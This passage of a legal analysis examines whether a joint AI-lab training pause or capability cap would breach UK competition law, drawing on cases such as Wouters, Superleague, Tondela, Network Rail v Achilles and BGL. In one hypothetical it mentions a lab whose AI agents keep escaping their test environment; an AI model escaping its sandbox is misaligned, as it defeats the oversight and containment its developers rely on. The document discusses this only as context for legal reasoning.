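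In some ways Ping had a better case than the labs would. Its ban was part of an agreement between a supplier and its dealers, which courts generally regard as less harmful than an agreement between competitors. No other golf club maker in the UK had a similar ban, so a golfer who wanted to buy online could choose another brand. If all the leading labs paused together, a customer who wanted a better model would have no comparable alternative. But the labs' aim is much more serious than Ping's, and may be harder to achieve by milder means.

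### A legitimate aim is one factor among several

On one reading of the paroxetine judgment, described in the previous section, an authority must show that an agreement has no plausible purpose except to restrict competition. That reading would help the labs, and the CAT adopted something close to it in a 2024 case about running shoes. Deckers, which supplies the HOKA brand, had stopped supplying a retailer that was selling surplus stock on a separate discount website. The CAT held that a term restricts competition by object if it does not plausibly pursue a legitimate aim, and ruled against Deckers.

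In the Court of Appeal's *Deckers UK Limited v Up & Running (UK) Limited* (2026), Lord Justice Green held that this was the wrong test. The paroxetine passages the CAT relied on concerned settlements of patent disputes, and they did not make an agreement's aim the only question. A court must also look at what the agreement provides and its legal and economic context. The CMA had intervened to argue for this approach, saying that even an agreement without a legitimate aim does not necessarily restrict competition by object.

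The ruling makes it harder for labs to argue that a credible safety purpose alone keeps a pause out of the object category. It also prevents the CMA from condemning a pause merely because it finds that purpose unconvincing. Lord Justice Green noted that in Ping the courts had considered the company's market share of up to 30%, the importance of online sales and the size of the dealer network, and had set these against the benefits of fitting. A real possibility of harm was not enough, because the harm had to be evident from the ban in its context.

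For a pause, the context would include the labs' market share and how far behind them other developers are. A pause by three labs that together hold most of the market would look worse than one by three small developers, however sincere they all were.

### Lawyers, swimmers and rules in the public interest

The labs would get more help from a principle that takes some restrictions outside the prohibition altogether. The Court of Justice set it out in Wouters (C-309/99) in 2002. Two Dutch lawyers wanted to practise in partnership with accountants, but the Dutch bar's rules forbade it. The bar feared that this would compromise lawyers' independence and their duty to keep clients' secrets, because an accountant may have to report on the same client's finances.

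The Court accepted that the rule could limit production and technical development, which is also the most natural way to describe what a pause would do. It still held that the rule did not breach the prohibition, because the bar could reasonably have considered the rule necessary for the proper practice of law in the Netherlands, and the restriction on competition was inherent in achieving that.

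The Court extended this reasoning to sport in Meca-Medina (C-519/04, 2006). Two long-distance swimmers who were banned after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone argued that the permitted limit was too low. The Court held that anti-doping rules could fall outside the prohibition because fair sport requires them, provided that the limits and penalties were no stricter than necessary. It found that the swimmers had not shown the nandrolone limit to be excessive, given what scientists knew at the time.

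This helps a lab that wants to defend a capability cap. A cap also needs a threshold that experts can only estimate, and Meca-Medina suggests a court would not demand certainty about where the danger begins. The labs would need to publish the evidence for their threshold and revise it as the science improved.

A restriction must now satisfy three conditions to benefit from the Wouters principle, as restated in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026):

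- It pursues a legitimate objective in the public interest that is not itself anti-competitive.
- The means are genuinely necessary for that objective.
- Any restriction of competition that is inherent in those means goes no further than necessary and, in particular, does not eliminate all competition.

The party relying on the principle has to prove all of this with convincing arguments and evidence.

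### Superleague and restrictions by object

Wouters and Meca-Medina left some doubt about whether the principle could apply to a restriction by object. The Court of Justice resolved that doubt in European Superleague Company (C-333/21) in December 2023. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, had refused to authorise a new competition between leading clubs and had threatened to expel clubs and players who took part. The Court held that rules requiring their approval restricted competition by object if no clear and fair criteria governed that approval. It also held that the Wouters principle cannot apply to a restriction by object, which can avoid the prohibition only by meeting the conditions for exemption.

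Under Superleague, the court first decides whether the pause is a restriction by object. If it is, the labs cannot rely on Wouters, even if the danger is real and the pause is the least restrictive way to reduce it. The labs would prefer the court to start with the danger and then ask whether the pause was a proportionate response.

The ruling would also matter if labs set up a body to decide who may train larger models. Suppose three leading labs agree that no member of their industry association may exceed a compute limit without approval from a committee on which all three sit. They could use the committee to hold back a fourth lab, as FIFA and UEFA could use their rules to keep out a rival competition. Published tests that apply equally to every lab would reduce this risk, as would having an independent panel apply them.

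### Whether a UK court would follow Superleague

Under section 60A, a UK court may choose whether to follow Superleague, but it must generally stay consistent with Wouters and Meca-Medina. Neither of those two earlier judgments expressly excluded restrictions by object, so a lab could argue that the older, broader version of the principle still applies in the UK.

That argument has two weaknesses. Both older cases concerned the restrictive effects of a rule, so a UK court could adopt the Superleague limit without contradicting either decision. And in Irish Beef, which also predates the cut-off, the Court said that the benefits of an agreement with a restrictive object could count only towards exemption. The same is true under Superleague for companies that acted for themselves, as the beef processors did.

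No UK judgment appears to have decided whether to adopt the Superleague limit. In Deckers, the Court of Appeal treated other parts of Superleague as confirming the established test for restrictions by object, and stressed that consistency gives businesses legal certainty. That suggests a UK court would probably follow the limit too, although the limit was not at issue in Deckers, which was a dispute about running shoes. A lab could argue that preventing a catastrophe is a special case under the "particular circumstances" factor in section 60A, but it would be unwise to rely on this when deciding whether to sign a pause.

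### The football clubs that stopped hiring in the pandemic

On 30 April 2026 the Court of Justice decided Tondela (C-133/24), whose facts resemble an AI pause more closely than those of any of its earlier cases on public-interest aims. Competitors responded to an emergency by agreeing to hold back for a time, and they announced the agreement publicly.

Portugal's football league suspended the 2019/2020 season in March 2020 because of COVID-19, with ten fixtures still to play in each of the top two divisions. On 7 April, the clubs in the First Division agreed by video call that none of them would hire a player who had ended his contract because of the pandemic. Most Second Division clubs joined the next day. The league's president took part in the First Division call, and the league issued press releases about the agreement. In 2022 the Portuguese competition authority found that the agreement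 restricted competition by object.

The Court agreed that a pact of this kind is normally a restriction by object, because clubs compete to recruit players and the pact shared players out between them. But it told the Portuguese court to examine the unusual circumstances before deciding. Many players' contracts were due to expire on 30 June, before the season could finish. Without some restriction, rich clubs could have hired players from their opponents mid-season. The pact's objective aims could therefore have been both to restrict competition for players and to protect competition on the pitch.

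The emergency could help excuse the clubs only because it had changed how competition worked in their industry. Labs that paused after a serious incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, would likewise have to explain how the incident had altered competition between them, perhaps by leaving customers unable to tell which models were safe to use.

The Court then said that the clubs' position was fundamentally different from that of companies whose other aims are legitimate but "neutral from a competition standpoint". Preventing a catastrophe would probably count as neutral, because its value has little to do with how much labs compete. The clubs also needed one another to stage a fair season, whereas a lab can sell a model without its rivals. Tondela therefore makes it easier to argue that circumstances matter, but harder to argue that safety is the kind of aim that can take an agreement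 out of the object category.

How closely a court looks at the circumstances also depends on how it classifies the agreement. In Tondela, the Court of Justice of the European Union listed limits on production capacity, alongside price-fixing, among the most harmful agreements. For these, it said, a court may consider only the context strictly necessary to establish a restriction by object. For other types, the court must look more deeply and find a "manifest anticompetitive rationale". The CMA would want to describe a pause as a limit on capacity, while the labs would want to describe it as a new type of agreement. Tondela does not bind UK courts either, but both sides could cite it.

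### Who can rely on a public-interest aim

The Dutch bar had legal powers to regulate lawyers, and the Olympic movement sets rules for sport, but the labs would be competitors acting for themselves. In Tondela, the Portuguese authority and the European Commission argued that only the rules of an association could benefit from the Wouters principle. The Court rejected that argument. The principle can apply whenever an association coordinates with its members, whatever form the coordination takes. An informal pact that the league had endorsed was therefore not automatically excluded.

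Three labs that sign a pause between themselves are not acting through an association. They could ask an industry body to endorse the pause, but that might not be enough. The Portuguese league had delegated powers to run professional football, but when the Court considered the context, it still distinguished the clubs' own pact from the rules of a governing body. A trade association that AI companies founded and pay for has no comparable public role.

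Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou had suggested further conditions in 2025, in two cases about FIFA's rules for football agents. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, he wanted some acceptance by the state, a transparent procedure and an aim linked to a recognised public interest. These conditions were advice to the Court, but they address the worry that companies could otherwise appoint themselves regulators of their own market.

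A lab that hoped to rely on Wouters should therefore involve a public body. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, might publish the danger threshold at which a pause would begin and decide when the labs had met the conditions for ending it. The labs would still be responsible for their agreement, since official encouragement is not a defence. But a court would have more reason to accept that the pause served a public interest, and to respect the judgment of whoever set the threshold. The court in Wouters gave the bar some latitude in deciding what was necessary, but a court would be less likely to give the same latitude to companies that might profit from the restriction.

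### A pause under the Wouters conditions

Suppose a UK court decides that the six-month pause restricts competition by effect but not by object. The Wouters principle could then apply if a suitable body backed the labs. Preventing mass harm is clearly a legitimate public objective, so the argument would be about whether the pause was suitable, necessary and proportionate.

The court would first ask whether the pause could achieve its aim. If a fourth lab outside the agreement is only two months behind and keeps going, the pause may delay the danger by only two months, however long the other three stop. They might use that time to prepare defences, but they would have to show that two months was long enough to make a difference. A pause that covers every lab near the frontier would be more effective, but it would also remove more competition.

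The labs would find it harder to show necessity. The court would ask whether a less restrictive measure would work equally well, such as longer testing before release, better security around training runs, or a public request for legislation. The CMA could point out that OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their own in 2026. Anthropic's argument that a lab achieves little by pausing alone would be a better answer here than at the object stage, because the court would be asking whether the aim required joint action. But the labs would need evidence that lone pauses had failed or would fail, such as records of rivals speeding up when one lab slowed down.

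The court would then consider whether the loss of competition was out of proportion to the danger. The labs could still compete on price, reliability and products built on existing models, so the pause would not eliminate all competition. They would have a stronger case for a pause that ended as soon as models passed specified tests than for one that lasted six months whatever the results. If safety researchers found a fix after six weeks, the other four and a half months would restrict competition for no public benefit.

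### Restrictions that a lawful deal cannot do without

Competitors with no public role can escape the prohibition by a different route. The seller of a business often promises not to compete with the buyer for a while. Suppose a baker sells her shop and its goodwill. If she could open another bakery next door the following week, her old customers would follow her and the buyer would lose the goodwill he paid for. Her promise restricts competition, but it escapes the prohibition because the sale is lawful and could not work without it. Lawyers call such a promise an ancillary restraint.

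The same idea applies to a network of authorised dealers like Ping's. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Rose explained that a manufacturer may forbid its dealers to resell to shops outside the network, because otherwise there would be no network. A cap on the number of dealers in an area is not essential in this way and may fall under the prohibition. LexisNexis' *AG opinion in CD Tondela* (2025) similarly notes that a promise not to hire another company's staff can be acceptable if it is ancillary to a lawful transaction.

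In a 2014 case about Mastercard's fees, the Court of Justice held that a restriction is ancillary only if the main arrangement would be impossible without it, not just more difficult or less profitable. The restriction must also be proportionate. Some US lawyers describe a looser standard. In PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, for instance, Minna Naranjo of the law firm Morgan Lewis speaks of a restraint that is "reasonably necessary" to a legitimate and efficient objective. She also warns companies not to rely on the doctrine alone in their legal analysis.

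UK courts apply the test strictly, as litigation over card fees shows. When supermarkets sued Mastercard, the company argued that without its fees, banks would have moved to Visa and its scheme would have collapsed. The Court of Appeal rejected this in 2018. It held that the test was whether a card scheme of that kind could operate at all without the restriction, so Mastercard's ability to survive against a particular competitor was irrelevant. A lab that says it cannot do safety work while its rivals race ahead is making much the same argument.

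### What a pause could be ancillary to

The labs would have to name a wider lawful arrangement that could not work without the pause. A joint safety project is the obvious candidate. Lawfare, a US website on law and security, lists several ways labs might cooperate on safety, including shared computing resources, common technical standards and pauses that begin when a model crosses a danger threshold. Most of these seem possible without a pause. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models, and neither had to stop training new ones to do so.

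Shared computing is a slightly better case. Suppose three labs each lend 20% of their chips to a joint safety project for three months. They cannot train models on those chips, and a promise to keep them available is essential to the project. But the project does not require anyone to stop training on the remaining 80%, so a promise to stop would need some other justification.

A narrower restriction could qualify. When one lab tests another's unreleased model, the results are of little use if the developer changes the model or releases it before the test ends. The two labs could reasonably agree that the developer will do neither during a two-week test. The developer could still train other models, and could release the tested one afterwards whatever the result. If it also promised not to release a model that failed, the CMA would ask why the testing needed that promise, since the tester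 can do its work and report its findings even if the developer ignores them.

Preventing a catastrophe is a goal, though the labs might call it the wider arrangement. The six-month agreement has no content without the promise to stop training, whereas the baker's sale would still be a sale without her promise, though a bad one for the buyer. A pause is therefore unlikely to be ancillary to anything unless it makes possible something the labs are already doing together.

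### The argument that preventing a catastrophe increases output

A more ambitious argument, based on the purpose of competition law, is that a pause expands output in the long run. If an AI catastrophe would destroy markets, an agreement that prevents it leaves customers with more goods and services. The temporary limit on training would then be ancillary to that expansion.

The economic point is coherent, but it depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose better models would be worth £100 billion a year to UK customers for ten years, and a six-month pause would cost £50 billion of that. Suppose also that a catastrophe would wipe out the entire benefit, and that the pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 1%. If the risk without a pause is 5%, customers can expect £950 billion without the pause and about £940 billion with it, so the pause reduces output. If the risk is 7%, they can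 expect £930 billion without the pause and about £940 billion with it, so the pause increases output. No expert can tell a court with confidence whether the risk is 5% or 7%.

The calculation also leaves out the deaths a catastrophe might cause, and preventing those deaths is the main reason for wanting a pause. They are a much stronger reason to act than lost software sales, but competition law has no simple way to count them as lost output.

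Even evidence that the pause increased output would not make it ancillary. Higher output would be a benefit of the agreement, and the paroxetine case shows that a court would expect proof that the benefit was significant and resulted from the agreement. Such a benefit would be weighed in full under an exemption, where the labs would also have to show that customers received a fair share of it.

Competition may reduce some of the danger. David Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, made this point in a personal capacity in *The Antitrust Implications of AI Systems with David Lawrence* (Rozenshtein, Patja and Lawrence, 2024). He said that competition between carmakers saves many lives each year beyond what regulation requires, because companies such as Volvo use safety to attract customers. He expected customers to want safe AI products too, though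 he accepted that some market failures need regulation. But the car example fits best when a fault hurts the buyer, and labs would want a pause mainly because of dangers to other people.

### How far safety could help the six-month pause

A safety motive would probably help the labs most as context when a court decides whether their pause restricts competition by object. If it persuaded the court to look at effects instead, the labs might also be able to rely on safety under the Wouters principle. They would have to show why the danger made this pause different from an ordinary limit on production. They would have the best chance with a short halt tied to published tests, with a public body deciding when it ended.

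The three labs should not count on the Wouters principle, because they would be acting without the kind of association that has been able to use it, and a UK court would probably follow Superleague and refuse to apply it to a restriction by object. The ancillary restraints doctrine depends less on who the parties are, but it would protect only small restrictions inside a genuine joint project, such as leaving a model unchanged while another lab tests it. It would not protect a general promise to stop training.

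## The Network Rail case on a safety rule judged by its effects

Ping restricted online sales so that golfers would buy clubs that fitted them. Network Rail, the public company that owns most of Britain's main railway lines, had the weightier aim of preventing deaths among people working near the tracks. It lost even though it made no money from its restriction and the CAT did not treat the restriction as one by object. Labs could therefore lose even if they were sincerely concerned about safety and persuaded a court to judge their pause by its effects.

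### One approved scheme for checking suppliers

A business that sends workers or machinery onto the railway must show that its safety systems are sound. Its customers often leave this check, known as supplier assurance, to a specialist. Network Rail accepted only one scheme, the Railway Industry Supplier Qualification Scheme (RISQS), which belonged to a non-profit industry body. The rule applied to about 1,500 potential suppliers and 175,000 workers through one access scheme, and to about 150 operators of track machinery through another. It covered them even when they worked for someone other than Network Rail.

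A company called Achilles operated RISQS until 2018, when two other companies took over. Achilles then wanted to offer a rival scheme, but Network Rail would not recognise it, so Achilles sued. It accepted that Network Rail could choose RISQS to check its own contractors, but objected to Network Rail making that choice for other buyers, such as train companies.

Network Rail argued that it was regulating safety, not doing business, and that it had imposed the rule on suppliers without any agreement. The Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected both points in *Achilles Information Limited v Network Rail Infrastructure Limited* (2019). It held that giving access to the tracks was part of running a railway business, and that suppliers who signed up to imposed terms had still made an agreement. AI labs would be no more likely to escape the prohibition by calling their pause self-regulation.

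### Why the CAT looked at effects

Achilles argued that the rule was a restriction by object, citing Irish Beef and Cartes Bancaires. It said the harm was evident from the rule itself, since no other scheme could qualify.

The CAT disagreed. It thought the rule was very different from fixing resale prices or dividing up customers, and noted that the schemes containing it existed to keep people safe. It also doubted that the rule had made much difference, because suppliers want to join the scheme that most buyers use and buyers want the one that most suppliers have joined. Everyone might have stayed with RISQS without the rule, and only evidence about its effects could show whether they would have.

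This passage helps labs less than it seems to, because Network Rail did not compete with Achilles or the suppliers bound by its rule, whereas a pause is an agreement between rivals. Labs also can hardly claim that a pause might make no difference if they say they need it to slow a race.

To prove that the rule restricted competition by effect, Achilles had to show a reasonable probability that it would worsen prices, output, innovation, variety or quality. The effect had to be more than insignificant, but not necessarily large. The CAT defined the market as supplier assurance for Britain's rail industry and asked what would have happened if the rule had never existed.

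The CAT found, on mixed evidence, that Achilles would have competed for at least a time, bringing somewhat lower prices and more varied services. Network Rail's own contractors would have kept using RISQS, Achilles had a reputation problem in the industry, and the business open to it might have been worth only £1.8 million. But the CAT gave significant weight to Achilles knowing the market, wanting to compete and believing it could. It also said it was not for Network Rail to "make the decision for other buyers and suppliers".

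On appeal, Network Rail complained that the CAT had not analysed market shares properly. It pointed out that its main access scheme accounted for only 29% of supplier assurance in the rail industry, under a 30% threshold in European Commission guidance. The Court of Appeal replied in *Network Rail Infrastructure v Achilles Information* (Henderson and Asplin, 2020) that such thresholds are only guidelines and that a court does not always need detailed data on market shares.

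### Why the safety argument failed

Nobody disputed that supplier assurance saves lives. Network Rail's witnesses described the 2004 accident at Tebay, in which a runaway trailer killed four railway workers. An earlier check on the trailer's operator had not covered the trailer itself, but the check's wording left this unclear. The CAT accepted that the accident illustrated how confusion about such checks can weaken safety.

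Network Rail claimed eight safety benefits for a single scheme, including consistent standards, less confusion and quicker action against unsafe suppliers. Its head of passenger and public safety feared a "race to the bottom", in which suppliers would choose the most lenient scheme. He also said the law required Network Rail to eliminate a risk where possible before trying to manage it, and that every extra scheme added risk.

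Network Rail had to show that its safety schemes could not achieve their purposes without the rule. It failed because the CAT found that a less restrictive alternative would work. Other companies could do the checks to the same standards as RISQS, with effective monitoring. They could link their computer systems to RISQS or give Network Rail free access to their data, and could take part in the industry forum that discussed the scheme. Network Rail did not appeal against the finding about the alternative.

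The CAT accepted that the witnesses were sincere but found weaknesses in their evidence. Some had imagined a railway with 15 or 20 competing schemes, when the realistic prospect was one more. General statements that complexity adds risk did not help much, because the CAT wanted to know the specific, practical consequences of a second scheme. Construction and the Norwegian oil industry, which are also dangerous, had several schemes. In May 2018 a senior Network Rail manager had defended the rule on efficiency grounds without mentioning safety. Network Rail had also not considered in detail how it might accommodate a rival scheme.

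Network Rail abandoned the rule in September 2020 and accepted other schemes if they passed an audit, paid a fee and provided a data link, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Achilles v Network Rail* (2022). The tribunal awarded Achilles damages of about £3.8 million, according to Frontier Economics' *CAT awards damages to Achilles Information Limited*.

A similar alternative to the six-month pause would let each lab train a larger model as soon as an independent auditor confirmed that it met a common safety standard. The labs' best answer would be that nobody yet knows how to write an adequate standard. If the labs could prove this, it would distinguish their case from Network Rail's, where the CAT could rely on published railway standards. The labs would also have better documents than Network Rail, because they gave safety as their reason from the beginning.

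The case applies more directly to the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI said they would admit. Each lab may choose METR, for example, to examine its own models. But if the leading labs agreed to recognise only METR's results, another testing organisation could bring much the same claim as Achilles.

### The section 9 exemption

Network Rail's remaining defence to the Chapter I claim was section 9 of the Competition Act. An agreement that restricts competition is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

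- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- It imposes only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving these things.
- It does not give the parties the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

Under section 9(2), whoever claims the exemption must prove that the agreement meets its conditions. A restriction by object can in principle qualify, because section 9 refers to "an agreement" without distinguishing between object and effect. That is why the Irish courts still had to consider an exemption for the beef processors after the European Court ruled against them. Labs could also use section 9 without acting through an association, whereas they would probably need one under the Wouters principle.

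Network Rail failed to prove any benefit from its rule. The CAT accepted that suppliers had been checked to a uniform standard, but thought this came from a good system of checks, not from excluding other schemes. Henderson and Asplin upheld this approach. If a wider arrangement can work without a restriction, the parties can rely only on benefits that come from the restriction itself.

The CAT also compared what the rule saved Network Rail with what competition would save customers. Network Rail estimated that one extra scheme would cost it at least £456,888 in the first year. The CAT thought Network Rail would need only about one more employee, costing at most £85,000, and some inexpensive technology. In a market worth £1.8 million, a price cut of about 5% would save customers as much as Network Rail would spend.

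### The six-month pause under the four conditions

**Proving a benefit.** Section 9 does not mention safety, but the CAT proceeded as though a proven safety benefit could count. The labs would have difficulty proving one, because the CAT required facts and data and said that economic theory alone was not enough. There are no statistics on AI catastrophes, so the labs would have to argue from smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and from faults they had found in their own models. They might show that their safety staff could fix a known list of serious faults in six months. A court could accept that this made the next models more reliable but still doubt that it had measurably reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

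They would also have to explain what would be different when the pause ended. If they spent the six months buying chips, they might then train much larger models than they otherwise would have, and the pause might only have postponed the danger.

The consumer-sharing condition normally requires that customers who lose from an agreement receive enough of its benefits to make up for their loss. A safety pause would mostly benefit other people. Suppose 20 million people in the UK use frontier models and 50 million do not. The pause costs each user £15 because better models arrive late, and the lower risk is worth £10 to every person, user or not. Users lose £300 million and gain £200 million, so the pause fails the condition. If a court also counted the £500 million gained by everyone else, the pause would pass.

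The Network Rail litigation does not settle whether a court may do so. Passengers and suppliers might both have gained from safer railways, but Achilles conceded that consumers would receive a fair share of any benefit from the rule.

**Showing that the labs had to act together.** The parties must show that no practicable and less restrictive measure would achieve the same benefit. The obvious alternative is for each lab to pause alone, and whether that would work depends on the danger. A lab whose agents keep escaping from its test environment can stop the escapes by halting its own work, whatever its rivals do. But pausing alone may achieve very little if the danger is that some lab will build a system capable of designing its own successor.

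OpenAI and Anthropic could cite their 2026 pauses as evidence that a pause gives safety staff time to fix problems. But the more successful those pauses were, the harder it would be to show that the labs needed an agreement.

A uniform pause could also be too blunt. A 1987 judgment that the Court of Appeal cited concerned German insurers with a real problem, falling premiums for industrial fire insurance. Their association recommended the same percentage increase to all of them. The European Court upheld the refusal of an exemption, partly because the increase also covered operating costs, which varied considerably between insurers. Labs differ in how much safety work they have left to do, so a court could similarly object to making them all stop for six months.

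**Leaving enough competition.** The CAT would have held that Network Rail failed this condition too, because its rule could eliminate competition to serve the suppliers and buyers covered by its two access schemes, even though they were only a segment of the market. An authority could argue that models larger than today's are also a substantial segment, and that the pause eliminates all competition in it. The labs would reply that new and existing models should be assessed together because customers choose between them, and that competition over existing models would continue.

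They could add that full competition would return after six months. Network Rail similarly argued that Achilles could bid for the RISQS work when the contracts next came up, but the CAT held, in the part of its judgment on abuse of dominance, that this did not compensate for eliminating competition in the meantime.

### What the CMA allows for environmental agreements

The CMA has taken a broader view of who must benefit when competitors cooperate against climate change. In the CMA's *Green agreements guidance*, published in October 2023, it explains how the Chapter I prohibition applies to businesses that work together for environmental reasons. Whether it sees an agreement as low-risk depends mainly on what the parties agree to do. It regards these as unlikely to infringe, provided that they follow the principles in the guidance:

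- setting non-binding targets for the industry
- helping businesses monitor and report on their own targets
- developing a product or carrying out an initiative that none of the parties could manage alone
- joining an environmental standard or phasing out unsustainable products
- agreements that cover less than 10% of the market and do not aim to restrict competition, for example by fixing prices

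Each lab can stop its own training but cannot stop the others, which weakens any argument that a pause is an initiative none of them could manage alone. An agreement to withdraw models with a known dangerous fault would be more comparable to the phasing out of unsustainable products. The CMA also lists agreements that are "very likely to be unlawful", including limits on quality or innovation as well as price-fixing, and an environmental purpose does not take them off the list. A pause or a capability cap would closely fit the description of a limit on quality or innovation.

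If an agreement needs an exemption, the CMA ordinarily asks whether its benefits to buyers of the product outweigh the extra cost to them. For agreements that help to combat climate change, it may count the benefits to all UK consumers. Slaughter and May's *CMA publishes its sustainability guidance* calls this a "more permissive approach". Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements* gives two of the CMA's examples of such agreements, one between delivery companies to switch to electric vehicles and one between home builders to install only products above a minimum standard of energy efficiency. Unlike the builders' standard, a capability cap would set a maximum.

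The CMA does not expect to take enforcement action against agreements that follow the guidance, and businesses can ask it for an informal view in advance. It had given its first such view by January 2024, according to Freeths' *Green Agreements* (2023). The CMA does not appear to have published anything equivalent for AI safety.

### Whether AI safety could get the same treatment

The labs' strongest argument for an analogy is that section 9 does not mention climate change either. The CMA reached its broader view on climate agreements by interpreting the words "allowing consumers a fair share", which would also apply to a pause. If those words allow it to count benefits to all UK consumers from a climate agreement, they do not obviously prevent it from doing the same for a pause.

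The two problems are also alike in some ways. Cleary Gottlieb's *Draft CMA Guidance on Environmental Sustainability Agreements* (2023), the law firm's response to the CMA's consultation, attributes long-term climate damage to market failures and collective action problems. A company that cuts its emissions alone bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. A lab that pauses alone would make the same argument about reducing the risk from AI.

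But the CMA had reasons for its exception that do not apply to AI. The UK has binding international commitments on climate change, and the CMA's *Draft Sustainability Guidance* cites the country's statutory target for 2050. Companies that cut emissions together help to reach that target, but Parliament has set no target for catastrophic risk from AI. Businesses can also measure the emissions they avoid in tonnes, while no agreed unit exists for a reduction in catastrophic risk.

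The exception is narrow even within environmental policy. It does not cover an agreement to stop polluting a river if the agreement has no effect on the climate. If the CMA had wanted to count benefits to the whole public whenever the public interest was strong enough, it could have extended the exception to such agreements.

Legislation on AI risk would make the analogy more persuasive, but the CMA would still have to decide to extend its approach, and its guidance does not bind the CAT. Even then, the labs would have solved only the problem of who benefits and would still have to meet the other three conditions.

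## How the effects of a pause on innovation would be judged

The labs need the section 9 exemption only if their pause restricts competition. If a court did not treat the pause as a restriction by object, the CMA, or a customer suing for damages, would have to prove its effects on competition. Achilles proved such effects against Network Rail by showing that it would probably have offered a rival scheme. For a pause, the main effect to prove would be lost innovation.

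### The steps of an effects case

The CMA would first define the market, meaning the products that customers treat as real alternatives to one another. It would then work out the counterfactual, which is how the labs would have competed without the pause. Next, it would explain how the pause weakened competition compared with that counterfactual, for example by removing each lab's fear that a rival would release a better model first. Finally, it would have to show that the harm was appreciable.

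The European Commission's 2014 notice on agreements of minor importance treats an agreement between competitors as too small to matter if their combined market share is no more than 10% and the agreement does not restrict competition by object. Three leading labs would together be well above 10%. Their size would not prove harm, though, and the CMA would have to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that harm was more likely than not.

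### Card fees and the choice of counterfactual

The leading UK authority on the counterfactual is the Supreme Court's judgment in *Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd v Visa Europe Services LLC and others* (2020), a later stage of the supermarkets' litigation over card fees. Visa and Mastercard set default interchange fees for banks that had not agreed their own, and shops' banks passed the cost on to the shops. The Court considered whether these fees restricted competition.

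Suppose a shop pays its bank £1 on a £100 sale, 80p of which covers the interchange fee. Every bank that wants the shop's business has to pay the same 80p, so the banks compete only over the other 20p. The courts compared this with a scheme that has no default fee and does not let the customer's bank demand one after the purchase. In that scheme, the shop could bargain over the whole charge. Slaughter and May's *Order almost restored* explains that the Court of Appeal had considered itself bound to use this counterfactual by the European Court's 2014 Mastercard judgment.

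Visa and Mastercard objected that competition would be no stronger in the counterfactual. According to slides by barristers at Matrix, they argued that a zero fee would also result from a collective agreement, and that banks would compete just as hard over their own margins either way. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* reports that all five Supreme Court justices rejected these arguments. The default fee had taken part of the shop's charge out of competition, and the charge would have been lower without it.

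The labs would similarly argue that they still compete as hard as ever on the price and reliability of their existing models. After the card-fee ruling, this would not be a complete answer, because an agreement can restrict competition by removing one element of it even if rivals compete on everything else. But the retailers in that case could also point to a higher charge. The CMA would need to show an equivalent effect, such as the loss of a better model that customers would probably have had.

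The 2014 judgment requires the counterfactual to be realistic. The CMA therefore could not assume implausibly rapid innovation without the pause, and the labs could not simply assert that they would all have stopped anyway.

### Why the CMA lost the Compare The Market case

The CMA failed to prove anti-competitive effects in its case against Compare The Market, a price comparison website owned by BGL. The site's contracts with 32 home insurers stopped them from offering lower prices on rival sites, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's summary of the case. The CMA thought these clauses weakened competition between the sites by giving rivals less reason to cut their commissions. If a rival cut its commission from £50 to £40, an insurer could not respond by charging £10 less on that site than on Compare The Market.

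In November 2020 the CMA decided that the clauses had restricted competition by effect between 2015 and 2017. It fined the company about £17.9 million. In August 2022, in BGL v CMA, the CAT set aside the decision and the fine.

One of the CMA's mistakes was its market definition, which focused on the services that comparison sites provide for home insurance. The CAT found this definition materially wrong. Comparison sites serve both insurers and people looking for cover, and Clifford Chance's *CAT overturns the CMA decision in BGL* (2022) discusses how this complicates the analysis. The CMA could repeat the mistake in a pause case if it counted only the leading labs' models and left out open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) that customers use instead.

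The CMA had also failed to prove that the clauses had any appreciable anti-competitive effects. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CAT sets aside CMA infringement decision on wide MFNs* (2022) identifies the shortage of quantitative and econometric evidence as one of the main reasons. Econometrics uses statistics to isolate the effect of one cause, such as the effect of a contract term on prices. Slaughter and May's *Most Favoured Nation Clauses Back in Favour?* (2022) says the CAT considered the evidence limited and anecdotal, and thought the CMA had relied heavily on theory.

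The theory that labs invest less when they no longer fear competition from one another is at least as plausible as the CMA's theory about comparison sites. After BGL, however, the CMA could not win on a plausible theory alone and would have to show that the pause had this effect on the labs involved.

The CAT might be less strict about the kind of evidence, though. Insurers quote prices to millions of people, so economists have plenty of data, but nobody can collect prices for a model that does not exist. In the Network Rail case, the CAT was willing to reach a view on mixed evidence about what Achilles would have done. The CMA would still be unwise to rely on interviews if it could have analysed the labs' schedules, test scores and sales figures.

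### Lost innovation in the Giphy merger

UK bodies have considered possible future innovation mainly in merger cases. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, bought Giphy, a library of short looping images that people add to their messages. Giphy had begun to sell advertising in the United States, letting companies such as Pepsi promote their own images. Meta closed that business when it took over. In November 2021 the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy, partly because Giphy might have grown into a rival in UK display advertising.

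Meta stressed in its *Main Parties Initial Submission on Remittal* (2022) that Giphy had no UK advertising customers and no UK revenue at the time of the deal. The two companies were therefore not yet competing for UK advertisers in the ordinary sense. The CMA relied instead on a loss of dynamic competition, which is rivalry through investment and the development of new or better products.

The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) explain how such a loss can hurt customers before any new product would have appeared. An established company invests now to protect profits that a newcomer could take later, and the newcomer invests to win those profits. A merger between the two weakens both incentives to invest.

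The CAT ruled on the Giphy merger in Meta v CMA in June 2022. It had "no hesitation" in upholding the CMA's finding that the merger substantially reduced dynamic competition, according to *Meta Platforms v Competition and Markets Authority* by Privacy International, a campaign group that had intervened in the case. Meta won on a procedural point about confidential material that the CMA had blacked out, so the CMA had to reconsider. It confirmed its decision that October.

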